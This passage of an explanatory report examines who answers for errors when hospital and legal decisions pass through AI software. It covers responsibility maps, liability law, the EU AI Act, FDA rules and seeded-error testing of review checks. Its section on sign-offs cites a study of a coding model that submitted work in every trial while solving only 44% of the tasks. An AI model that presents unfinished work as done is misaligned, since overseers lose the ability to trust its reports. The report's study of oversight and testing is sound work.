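To answer for the whole decision, the officer needs regular hours for the work as well as a sign-off before launch. She should receive a sample of summaries with the original letters, along with reports of errors and near misses, and she needs the power to delay a launch or switch the software off. The log should cover the whole workflow, because she can still miss hazards that arise between programs if she reviews each one separately.

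For PxDx, the equivalent would be a clinician who regularly compared denied claims with the patients' files. She might have noticed a patient who couldn't get a test covered without already having the diagnosis the test was meant to establish. But she would work for the company that saves money on each denial, so she would need protection if her findings cost it money.

### Handing over responsibility along with the case

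Responsibility can also get lost when one person passes a case to another. I-PASS is a structured routine for hospital handoffs. The person handing over says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what still has to be done and explains what might go wrong. The person taking over then repeats the main points back.

In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after trainee doctors adopted the handoff program.

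| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harms per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Minutes per patient for the spoken handoff | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harms by 30%, with almost no extra handoff time. The study had no control hospitals, but unpreventable harms did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. The programme also included training and a campaign to promote the routine, so the format alone may not explain the whole improvement.

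These handoffs were between people, but a program can't take responsibility for what it passes on. A hospital could still require the summary to have a fixed line for allergies. If the line reads "none found in the letter", the physician at least has a claim she can check. But if she takes it to mean that the man has no allergies, it could do more harm than a blank space, so the line should include an instruction to ask him.

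Structured handoffs would have helped little at Cigna unless doctors also had more time to review each claim. Former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked basic information about the patient. A better form could have included that information and the reason for the test, but nobody can read such a form in 1.2 seconds. The doctor would also have needed the right to send an incomplete claim back without it counting against her on the scorecard.

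### Does naming one person create a scapegoat?

One objection is that this arrangement produces the moral crumple zone Elish warned about. If the hospital names the physician as decision owner, an investigator has even more reason to blame her and look no further. She might also protect herself by ordering needless tests or refusing software that would help her patients.

The objection is right about owners who have only a title. An organisation that makes someone answerable without giving her time, evidence and authority has mainly chosen whom to blame. But no longer naming an owner wouldn't remove the blame, because the physician still signs the prescription and an inquiry would probably still start with her.

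A better protection is to write down in advance what each owner needs and who answers if she doesn't get it. If the physician reports that she has no time to open the letters and the hospital carries on anyway, responsibility for an omission that the letter would have revealed should pass to the manager who accepted that risk. Similarly, under the UK test of reasonable steps, a manager who did what she reasonably could has a defence even if something goes wrong. How a court divides the loss is a separate matter.

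### A responsibility map for the hospital

A map for the man with pneumonia could look like this. The times are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own.

| What someone must answer for | Who | Time | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing letters with summaries, and anything missing from this map | Chief medical officer | Half a day before launch, then two hours a month | Omission rates, incidents and complaints about lack of time | Can withdraw the summaries and pay for more staff |
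| Risks from both programs and from their combined use | Clinical safety officer | One day a week | Hazard logs and a sample of summaries with their letters | Can block a launch or an update |
| Correct allergies and current medicines in the summary | Admitting nurse | Two minutes per patient | The letter and the patient | Can correct the summary or mark it unsafe |
| Reading the scan and reporting urgent findings | Radiologist | Normal reading time | The scan with and without the mark, and the reason for referral | Can overrule the mark and call the physician |
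| The treatment as a whole | Physician, as decision owner | Five minutes beyond the consultation | The letter, the report and the patient | Can delay treatment and send back any earlier step |

In the map, the nurse and the physician each have a chance to discover the man's allergy before he receives amoxicillin. If the physician relies entirely on the nurse's check, she is unlikely to catch an allergy the nurse missed, so she should ask him about allergies again before prescribing a drug that could kill him.

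The first row covers whatever the other rows leave out. If an update makes the software leave out kidney disease, no nurse is assigned to check for that, so the chief medical officer answers for it until someone else takes it on. That gives the chief medical officer a reason to keep the map up to date.

The nurse's row is the most likely to fail. With 40 admissions a day, her two minutes per admission add up to 80 minutes of work that mostly finds nothing, and a manager looking for savings will notice it. If the hospital cuts that time, it should put the chief medical officer's name in her row the same day.

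## Who is liable when a split decision goes wrong

Within the hospital, a responsibility map settles who has to explain the amoxicillin, but it doesn't bind a court. If the patient sues, he can usually claim the same loss from several parties, and he has to prove something different against each.

### What the patient has to prove

His claim against the physician would be for negligence. In England, the United States and countries with similar law, he has to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she did less than a reasonably careful physician would have, and that this caused the shock. She clearly owed him a duty of care. She could argue that her colleagues rely on the summaries too, but this defence would probably fail because asking about allergies before giving penicillin is such basic practice.

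If the hospital employs the physician, it normally has to pay for her negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. (Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable.) The patient can also claim that the hospital was itself negligent in replacing the letter with a summary without finding out what the summaries leave out. To prove this, he needs internal records, such as results from testing the summaries or complaints from staff.

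A US patient suing the software company would typically argue that its product was defective. He could point to a safer design, such as one that copies the allergy passage word for word, or to a missing warning. The company might reply that a trained professional was supposed to verify the output and that software isn't legally a product, a question on which US courts have disagreed. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article about the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in healthcare.

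The company that supplied the underlying language model would probably be even harder to hold liable. In the US, the patient would generally have to show that the model itself was defective, or that its supplier took a substantial part in building it into the summarising software. A general-purpose model that sometimes omits facts may be acceptable for summarising meetings, so the mistake may have been using it for referral letters without a safeguard.

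Splitting the work can also make causation harder to prove. The patient usually has to show that he would more likely than not have escaped harm if the defendant had been careful. Suppose three organisations each carelessly skipped a check, and each check would have caught 40% of omissions independently of the others. Together the three checks would have caught 78% (1 − 0.6³). But each organisation can argue that its check would probably have missed the error, so the patient could lose against all three. If one hospital had skipped all three checks, he would win. Some courts, but not all, relax the rule, for instance by compensating a patient for a lost chance.

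### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overruled the AI

*The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, *Nature Health*, March 2026) uses an invented case because most malpractice claims settle out of court and the rest take years. In the case, as described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding in the brain, and ordered a CT scan first. An AI system correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug, which caused irreversible brain damage.

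The researchers randomly gave 282 adults one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, he read it without the AI, then again with the flag, and came to the same conclusion both times. Participants judged whether he had used the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use.

With a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. With two readings, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. By a standard calculation from these counts, the difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 33. (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors in the single-reading group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the counts give 41%.)

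The radiologist's error and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, and the researchers didn't test why the jurors' answers differed. Jurors may have taken the extra reading as a sign of diligence. Or they may have thought that a radiologist who had already formed a view was disagreeing with the AI, while one who hadn't was ignoring a warning.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with more than 1,300 participants, used the same missed bleed and a missed chest abnormality. The table combines its results for the bleed, reported in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), with the newer study's results.

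| What the mock jurors read about the missed bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Earlier study: no AI | 56% |
| Earlier study: AI missed it too | 50% |
| Earlier study: AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often it does | 33% |
| Earlier study: AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| Newer study: AI found it, one reading | 75% |
| Newer study: AI found it, two readings | 53% |

The two readings seem to have cancelled the extra blame for contradicting a correct AI. But the comparison with the case without AI uses results from two different studies, so it is less reliable than the comparison within the newer study.

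### The incentive to agree with the AI

Radiologists can conclude from this that "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," co-author Grayson Baird told Penn State. A radiologist who doubts an AI flag can protect herself by reporting a possible abnormality anyway. The patient then goes through further tests, which cause worry and cost money.

In the stroke case, a false alarm could do more harm than that, because a patient who could have benefited from t-PA might not get it. The newer study didn't ask jurors to judge a radiologist who followed a wrong flag, but older experiments by Tobia and colleagues suggest that they might be lenient. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, the researchers found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to the use of AI in precision medicine,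 where doctors tailor treatment to the individual patient. If real juries think the same way, the law rewards automation bias, because following the AI's recommendation is legally safer for the clinician whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

Telling jurors how often the AI fails may weaken this incentive. In the earlier study, when the AI had also missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but a third did if they knew the AI's false omission rate (the share of scans it clears that do contain an abnormality). Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people who knew the error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly contradicted the AI. A hospital that measures its software's errors may therefore protect its radiologists as well as its patients, if the court admits the figures as evidence.

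Reading every scan twice takes longer, and Bernstein leaves it to each practice to weigh the time against the lower legal risk. The legal benefit doesn't depend on the second reading catching anything. The veterinary radiologists who judged first hardly ever changed their answers, so a hospital could introduce two readings on its lawyers' advice, and its radiologists could rush through both.

A recorded first reading could even count against the radiologist. If she saw the bleed unaided but changed her mind after the AI found none, the record would show that she had been right at first. The study doesn't show how jurors would react to this, because the AI was correct in both versions.

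Unlike real jurors, the participants read a short written case and answered alone online, without expert witnesses, cross-examination or deliberation. They decided only whether the radiologist had met his duty, not how much the patient should receive. At a trial, the patient's lawyer would probably show the jury the scan with the bleed circled, which might make two failed readings look worse than one. The result is good evidence that workflow can affect blame, but hospitals shouldn't expect the same 22-point drop in verdicts against them in real trials.

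### Software as a product in EU law

In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes it easier to claim against the software company and its suppliers. It expressly treats software as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

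If the company argues that its instructions told physicians to check every summary, courts also have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. After decades of research on automation bias, a company can hardly claim it couldn't foresee that a busy physician would accept a summary without checking it.

The patient may not know how the software works, so once he has presented a plausible claim, he can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or the link is likely.

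Under these rules, if the language model made the summarising software defective, the patient can claim his whole loss from either the software company or the model's supplier. The supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the software company's design or instructions. Neither company owes the patient less if the physician was also careless, although national law may let it recover a share from her or from the hospital.

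The directive generally doesn't cover the physician or the hospital, whose liability still depends on national law. But a hospital that substantially modifies the software and puts it into service can become liable as a manufacturer. The directive covers only certain kinds of loss, mainly injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so someone who is denied a loan because of a wrong credit score can't claim compensation under it.

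Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. For older software, patients have to rely on rules based on the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long argued over whether those rules cover software. Patients in a country that misses the deadline would be in a weak position, because a person normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

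### When an early step is already the decision

Credit scoring shows how splitting a decision can leave a person without rights against anyone. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

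She asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but refused to reveal what went into the calculation or how much each item counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can demand meaningful information about the logic involved.

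SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed it hadn't made a decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have had a right to an explanation only from the bank, which couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The judges reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies get around Article 22 of the GDPR by dividing the work between them.

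The legal status of an early step depends on what happens later. In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot points out that the same credit score can be a decision when one bank uses it as its only test, but not when another weighs it with other facts. This is awkward for the credit agency, which has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how a bank will use the score. Genicot suggests that courts could treat every credit score as a decision.

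German courts have disagreed about how much reliance is enough. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that a regional court in Bayreuth presumed the score decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded a claimant €3,000. A regional court in Bamberg awarded €1,000. SCHUFA said it would appeal. Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg instead demanded concrete proof that the score had determined the decision. That proof is hard for an applicant to obtain because it is in the lender's files.

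In November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the case to the CJEU, ruled for the woman. TeamBank had argued that income and existing debts counted too, but the court found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient. SCHUFA must explain which of her data produced the score and rank them by influence, but it can keep its formula secret. The court gave permission to appeal.

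A lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 has to show that it really considers other evidence. This could encourage lenders to check each case properly, or just to have an employee glance at each refusal and record that she considered everything. Like a decision owner who never stops a case, staff who never approve an applicant scoring below the usual limit are probably deciding by the score alone.

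The judgment is harder to apply to the hospital. A program's estimate that a man has an 80% probability of pneumonia is quite like a credit score, and if physicians nearly always follow such estimates, a lawyer could argue that the program makes the decision. A summary that omits the man's allergy differs because it predicts nothing about him. The CJEU's reasoning fits the summary well, since the physician can't explain a summary she didn't write, but the court didn't consider such a case.

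### Who has to do what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone sues. For "high-risk" systems, it distinguishes the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it at work. In the hospital example, the provider would be the software company and the deployer would be the hospital.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider has to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

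Awareness offers limited protection, since the students in the flight simulations knew that the aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty of awareness will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a warning appears on the screen much more easily than whether a physician had time to act on it.

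The deployer has more control over such conditions. According to the Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system may be dangerous, the deployer must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. "Support" could plausibly include enough time to open the letter, but the article doesn't specify an amount of time.

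For remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two officers who compare the same two photographs may well make the same mistake, though. Countries can also waive the two-person rule for the police if they consider it disproportionate. Even then, the police can't make a decision that harms someone legally based solely on a match from recorded footage. Detroit accepted a very similar rule after the arrest of Robert Williams.

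Under the Commission's text of *Article 25*, a hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it didn't build the system, when it puts its own name on it, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital would probably become a provider if it set up a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first. The original provider then has to give the hospital documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

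The provider and the supplier of a model or other component must also agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often more complex and change more than the roles in the Act suggest. For the summarising software, a useful agreement would require the model's supplier to announce updates so that the company can retest for missing allergies.

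None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also may not cover the hospital's most dangerous step, summarising. Software that marks a suspicious area on a scan is normally a medical device. A summarising program may or may not be one, depending largely on the purpose its maker declares. If it counts as an administrative tool, Article 14 may not apply.

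Breaking the EU's AI Act can lead to a fine, but the money doesn't go to the patient. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people claim for harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The Act can still help a patient indirectly, because under the revised Product Liability Directive a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. For medical devices, the new product liability rules will apply almost 20 months before the Act's high-risk duties do.

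### The FDA's test of independent review

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a law of 2016 determines which decision-support software counts as one. The software escapes regulation if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
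- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. Its 2022 guidance had favoured lists of options, but the agency said it would now generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is easier to use, but a list at least shows the physician that there are alternatives.

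The flagging software fails the first condition because it analyses images, so it remains a device. A program that recommends antibiotics could meet all four conditions. It might show the guideline it followed, the diagnosis and the patient's recorded allergies. But if it took the allergies from the faulty summary, the physician could check every step shown and still agree to amoxicillin. Her review would be independent only if the screen also directed her back to the letter.

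The test concerns the software's design and intended use. It doesn't measure whether clinicians review the basis for a recommendation or have time to. Passing it isn't a defence against a lawsuit, although a company could use it as an argument. The more clearly the software displays the basis for a recommendation, the more easily the company can say that the physician should have noticed the error.

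Regulation can also block claims. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest form of approval. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes that give their makers much less protection, and the rule doesn't cover software that isn't a device.

### A signature under somebody else's outline

Several people can work on a legal brief before a lawyer signs it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in federal court in California, two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who didn't know where the material came from and used it in the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

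Michael Wilner, the special master the court had appointed to handle part of the case, looked up some of the decisions in the brief because they seemed persuasive, but he couldn't find them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. When he asked about two of the citations, the lawyers removed them and filed a new version, which still contained at least six errors.

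In May 2025, Wilner struck out the briefs, refused the request they supported and ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100 towards the other side's costs. He didn't punish any lawyer individually, partly because the lawyers had admitted the mistake and apologised. The plaintiff also lost out, because the request had been made on her behalf.

One of the rules he applied was Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of her knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry. Her firm is normally responsible too. Whether the false citation came from software or from a colleague at another firm makes no difference, because the person who presents the document to the court has the duty to inquire.

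Wilner also wrote that the first lawyer had put his colleagues at risk by passing on the outline without revealing its origin. The recipients might have read it differently if the lawyer had noted at the top that AI had produced the citations and nobody had verified them. They would still have had to check the citations, but the outline wouldn't have looked like work a colleague had already done.

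A signature rule suits citations because the signer can check them against an independent source. Checking 27 citations at an assumed five minutes each takes two and a quarter hours, which is reasonable for a brief. The same rule would mainly create a moral crumple zone if it were applied to a doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds or a physician who never receives the letter.

### Who pays and which checks the rules encourage

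| Rule | Who bears the cost | Check it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | The clinician and often the hospital | A recorded reading before the AI's answer | Can make it safer to agree with the AI |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | The software company and its suppliers | Testing before sale, and designs that allow for hurried users | Doesn't usually cover the hospital's own choices |
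| GDPR, Article 22 | The company whose score settles the case | Weighing evidence other than the score | No clear measure of strong reliance |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers, through fines | Trained overseers who can override the system | Pays the patient nothing, and its high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| FDA guidance | The maker, if its software needs clearance | A display of the basis for each recommendation | Doesn't test whether anyone reads it |
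| Rule 11 | The lawyer who signs and her firm | Checking each citation at its source | Needs a signer with time and access |

For workflow designers, the product liability rules are probably the most helpful of these, because they give the software company a financial reason to prevent the omission. Patients are better off when both the company and the care provider can lose money over the same error. If only the physician is liable, the company has little reason to spend money on a better summary, and if only the company is liable, the hospital has less reason to give physicians time to read.

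The inexpensive safeguard suggested earlier, displaying the original allergy passage with the summary, would also help under nearly all of these rules. The physician could show that she looked at the passage, the company could defend its design, and others could review the basis for a recommendation.

Contracts can shift the cost again after a court has decided. If the hospital's licence limits the software company's liability to, say, a year's fees, the hospital could end up paying most of a large claim that the software caused. The company may have accepted a similar limit from its model supplier. Before the hospital replaces the letters, whoever approves the purchase should read those clauses, and the hospital should ask its insurer whether its policy covers errors that began in software.

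## Testing the workflow and tracing its errors

Under the responsibility map, an admitting nurse has two minutes to compare each summary with the letter. Nobody knows yet whether she would find a missing allergy in that time. The hospital probably has related figures, such as the software's accuracy, how often staff override it and how many cases have a signature, but none of these measures how many errors the checks catch.

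### What the usual figures leave out

A step's accuracy shows how often it produces errors, but not whether those errors are caught later. In the amoxicillin case, the radiologist's reading would count as correct. If four steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, about 19% of cases contain at least one error. The four accuracy figures would be the same whether checks caught nearly all of those errors or almost none.

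The override rate is the share of outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. It equals

e × c + (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the catch rate and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The table uses invented numbers and sets f to zero.

| | Wrong summaries per 1,000 | Catch rate | Overrides | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
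| Faultless software, careful nurse | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed software, nurse who never looks | 50 | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| Flawed software, careful nurse | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Bad software, hurried nurse | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |

The first two nurses never override the software, one because it is right and the other because she doesn't look at its output. The last two override it equally often, but one lets through 16 times as many errors as the other. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the software has improved or that the staff have stopped reading its output.

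A sign-off shows only that someone had the chance to object, and finished work is weak evidence that the work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks according to an external test. Jarmak also distinguishes effective gates from advisory reviews, in which a rejection is recorded but the work can still go ahead. A hospital can find out which kind it has by rejecting an order in a test system and checking whether the pharmacy can still dispense the drug.

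### Planting errors and counting where people catch them

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant known mistakes, or seeded errors, and count how many the checks reject. Natural errors are usually too rare for this. If one summary in 200 leaves out a dangerous fact, someone would have to compare about 11,800 summaries with their letters to find 59 omissions. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

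Suppose the hospital takes 30 closed cases in which the letter mentions a drug allergy and deletes the allergy from each summary. It mixes them with unaltered cases and has staff process them all at their normal pace. For each deleted allergy, it records the first check that rejected the summary or the order based on it. The results here are invented, and the intervals are standard Wilson intervals for a proportion.

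| Check | Omissions that reached it | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting nurse | 30 | 18 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| Physician | 12 | 4 | 33% | 14% to 61% |
| Pharmacist | 8 | 2 | 25% | 7% to 59% |
| All three | 30 | 24 | 80% | 63% to 90% |

Each later check receives only the errors that earlier checks missed, so the table shows how much that check adds, including the effect of correlated misses. The step where an error is planted matters because one planted in the final order would test the pharmacist but not the nurse.

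Thirty cases give only a rough estimate. The workflow might catch as few as 63% of such omissions or as many as 90%, so a hospital that needs 95% can't claim to have it. The smallest test that could support a claim of at least 95% has 59 omissions, and the checks must catch all of them. If the true catch rate were only 95%, the probability of catching all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, just under the usual limit of 5%. With 58 cases, it would be 5.1%.

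A single miss raises the requirement to 93 cases, and two misses raise it to 124. Even a workflow that catches 98% of omissions has only about a 30% chance of passing the 59-case test, so a hospital that can run a larger test should do so and decide in advance how many misses to allow.

This arithmetic treats the cases as independent. If one nurse reviews all 59, the result applies only to her, so the hospital should spread the cases over several people and shifts. Each kind of error also needs its own test, because a nurse who reliably finds missing allergies may overlook a "moderate" that was changed to "severe". The hospital also has to count how many unaltered cases staff reject, because a nurse who rejects every case would catch every error.

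Reviewers who find an error in every second case will soon look harder than they normally would, so the test would probably overstate their catch rate. Putting errors in only one case in 20 reduces this problem, but 59 errors then require 1,180 cases, or about 39 hours of work at two minutes each.

Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined tests in which a language model has to find the faulty step in an AI agent's work. In one set of 311 runs with errors planted by researchers, a simple word-based classifier found the faulty step every time. It scored each step separately, so it couldn't have noticed contradictions between steps and was evidently detecting traces that the planting had left in the wording.

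A second test contained both kinds of error. A similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while the language model GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The two methods tied overall, although the classifier was much worse at finding the errors that agents make on their own. (Most planted errors came from different kinds of tasks than the natural ones, which may explain part of the gap.)

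Nurses could notice similar traces, such as an abrupt gap where the allergy used to be. The best seeded errors therefore copy omissions the software has made. If it tends to leave out allergies that the letter mentions in passing, the test should use such letters.

### Keeping seeded errors away from patients

Before launch, the hospital can run the whole test in a copy of its system that is not connected to the pharmacy or to live patient records. A planted omission can then reach a prescription without anyone receiving the drug.

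Tests during normal work are riskier. Airport security has a useful model, in which software projects fictional weapons onto X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener straight afterwards that the image was a test. A hospital could similarly place an occasional test case among the nurse's real ones, under rules such as these:

- Every test case is an invented patient or a copy of a closed case. Nobody alters the record of a patient under treatment.
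- The software blocks test cases from creating an order, a dose or a bill, whatever the reviewer decides. The hospital tries out this block with a harmless error first.
- The nurse learns that it was a test as soon as she has decided, and the case goes no further.
- One person on duty has a list of the test cases, can stop the test at any time and accounts for every case at the end.
- Staff know that tests take place and that managers won't use a miss to punish them.

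The last rule may make staff a little more careful, which would inflate the measured catch rate. That is better than a nurse discovering that her employer has been secretly testing her with planted errors. Because each case stops at the nurse's screen, a live test measures only her check. To find out what the physician and the pharmacist add, the hospital has to use the separate copy.

### Before launch and during use

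Seeded errors are one part of a longer procedure. The first four steps come before launch:

1. Decide which errors matter and how many of each may get through.
2. Run closed cases from the referral letter to the treatment, and have clinicians who know the full file judge the result. If possible, compare it with the same work done by one doctor.
3. Plant errors at each step and at each handoff, and count where staff catch them.
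4. Reject a case at every check and confirm that the work really stops.

After launch, three more keep the results up to date:

5. Compare a random sample of accepted outputs with their sources, including the ones that nobody questioned.
6. Add a few live test cases every month.
7. Repeat the third and fourth steps whenever the software, the screen or the workload changes.

The random sample measures how many natural errors get past the checks, which seeded errors can't do. If an auditor compares 400 accepted summaries with their letters and finds two dangerous omissions, the rate is 0.5%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 1.8%. At five a month, the test cases take a year to reach 60, barely enough for the 59-case test, and by then the software may have changed several times.

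### Releasing some outputs without review

If the software is good enough, a hospital may want to stop checking part of its output. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a way to decide which part. In their setup, one AI model writes an answer, and a second scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first model can then revise its answer, making up to ten attempts in all. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. The first answer to reach the minimum score is released without human review. If none reaches it within the allowed attempts, the task goes to a human expert.

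The scoring model may be wrong, so experts first evaluate a sample of the answers that each rule would release. For each rule, the method calculates how likely the experts would be to find so few errors if the true error rate were at the organisation's limit. It approves the rule only if that probability is very small. Among the approved rules, it picks the one that seems to release the most answers.

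For a single rule and a limit of 5%, the earlier calculation applies, and 59 correct answers out of 59 would be enough. Cho and Sun tested 30 rules at once, which makes it more likely that a rule will pass by luck, so the test has to be stricter. In their settings, 88 correct answers out of 88 would guarantee approval for a rule that allows all ten attempts.

They tested the method on questions about financial reports, requiring 90% confidence that the chosen rule would keep errors to at most 5% of released answers. They repeated the selection 30 times with different samples and compared it with rules that rely only on repeated high scores.

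| How the organisation decides what to release | Answers released | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated with 1,000 expert evaluations | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated with 5,000 expert evaluations | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 in a row | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

The rise from 2.5% to 24.2% is an average over the 30 repetitions, which makes it look more gradual than it was. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved a rule in three repetitions and sent everything to experts in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved a rule in 29. It was the same rule each time, requiring a perfect score within ten attempts, and it released a quarter of the answers. The extra evaluations supplied the evidence that this rule was safe enough to use, but didn't improve the AI.

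This rule released 250 answers on the 1,000 test questions, and three were wrong, which gives the error rate of 1.2%. That rate is below the limit but less precise than it looks, because its interval runs from about 0.4% to 3.5%.

The guarantee assumes that the pilot tasks are independent of each other and typical of later work, that both AI models stay exactly as they were, and that the experts' judgements are correct. In the case study, these judgements came from the benchmark's answers and a corrected automatic grader, with AI-assisted review and a researcher for the ambiguous cases. No working financial experts took part. Cho and Sun also left out 377 questions because they couldn't establish a reliable answer, which a hospital can't do with its unclear cases.

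Gathering the evidence takes a lot of time. If evaluating an answer takes as long as doing the task, the time spent on 5,000 evaluations is recovered only after 20,000 further tasks, unless the pilot cases were work that needed doing anyway. Halving the distance between the true error rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of evaluations needed. In a simulation, 600 were enough when the error rate was five percentage points below the limit, and 16,300 when it was one point below.

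A 5% limit would also be unacceptable for missing allergies. To show that fewer than 0.5% of released summaries omit an allergy, a hospital would need 598 summaries in a row without such an omission. The limit also applies to the average, so the few errors that get through could all be of the most dangerous kind. A sensible compromise is to release routine parts of a summary this way and have a person keep checking allergies and current medicines.

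### What a record has to hold

When something does go wrong, the hospital needs to know what happened at each step. The final summary and a signature aren't enough. For the amoxicillin case, a usable record would contain the following:

| Item | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The input to each step | Whether the software received all four pages of the letter |
| The output of each step, as stored at the time | Whether the allergy was missing from the summary or got lost later |
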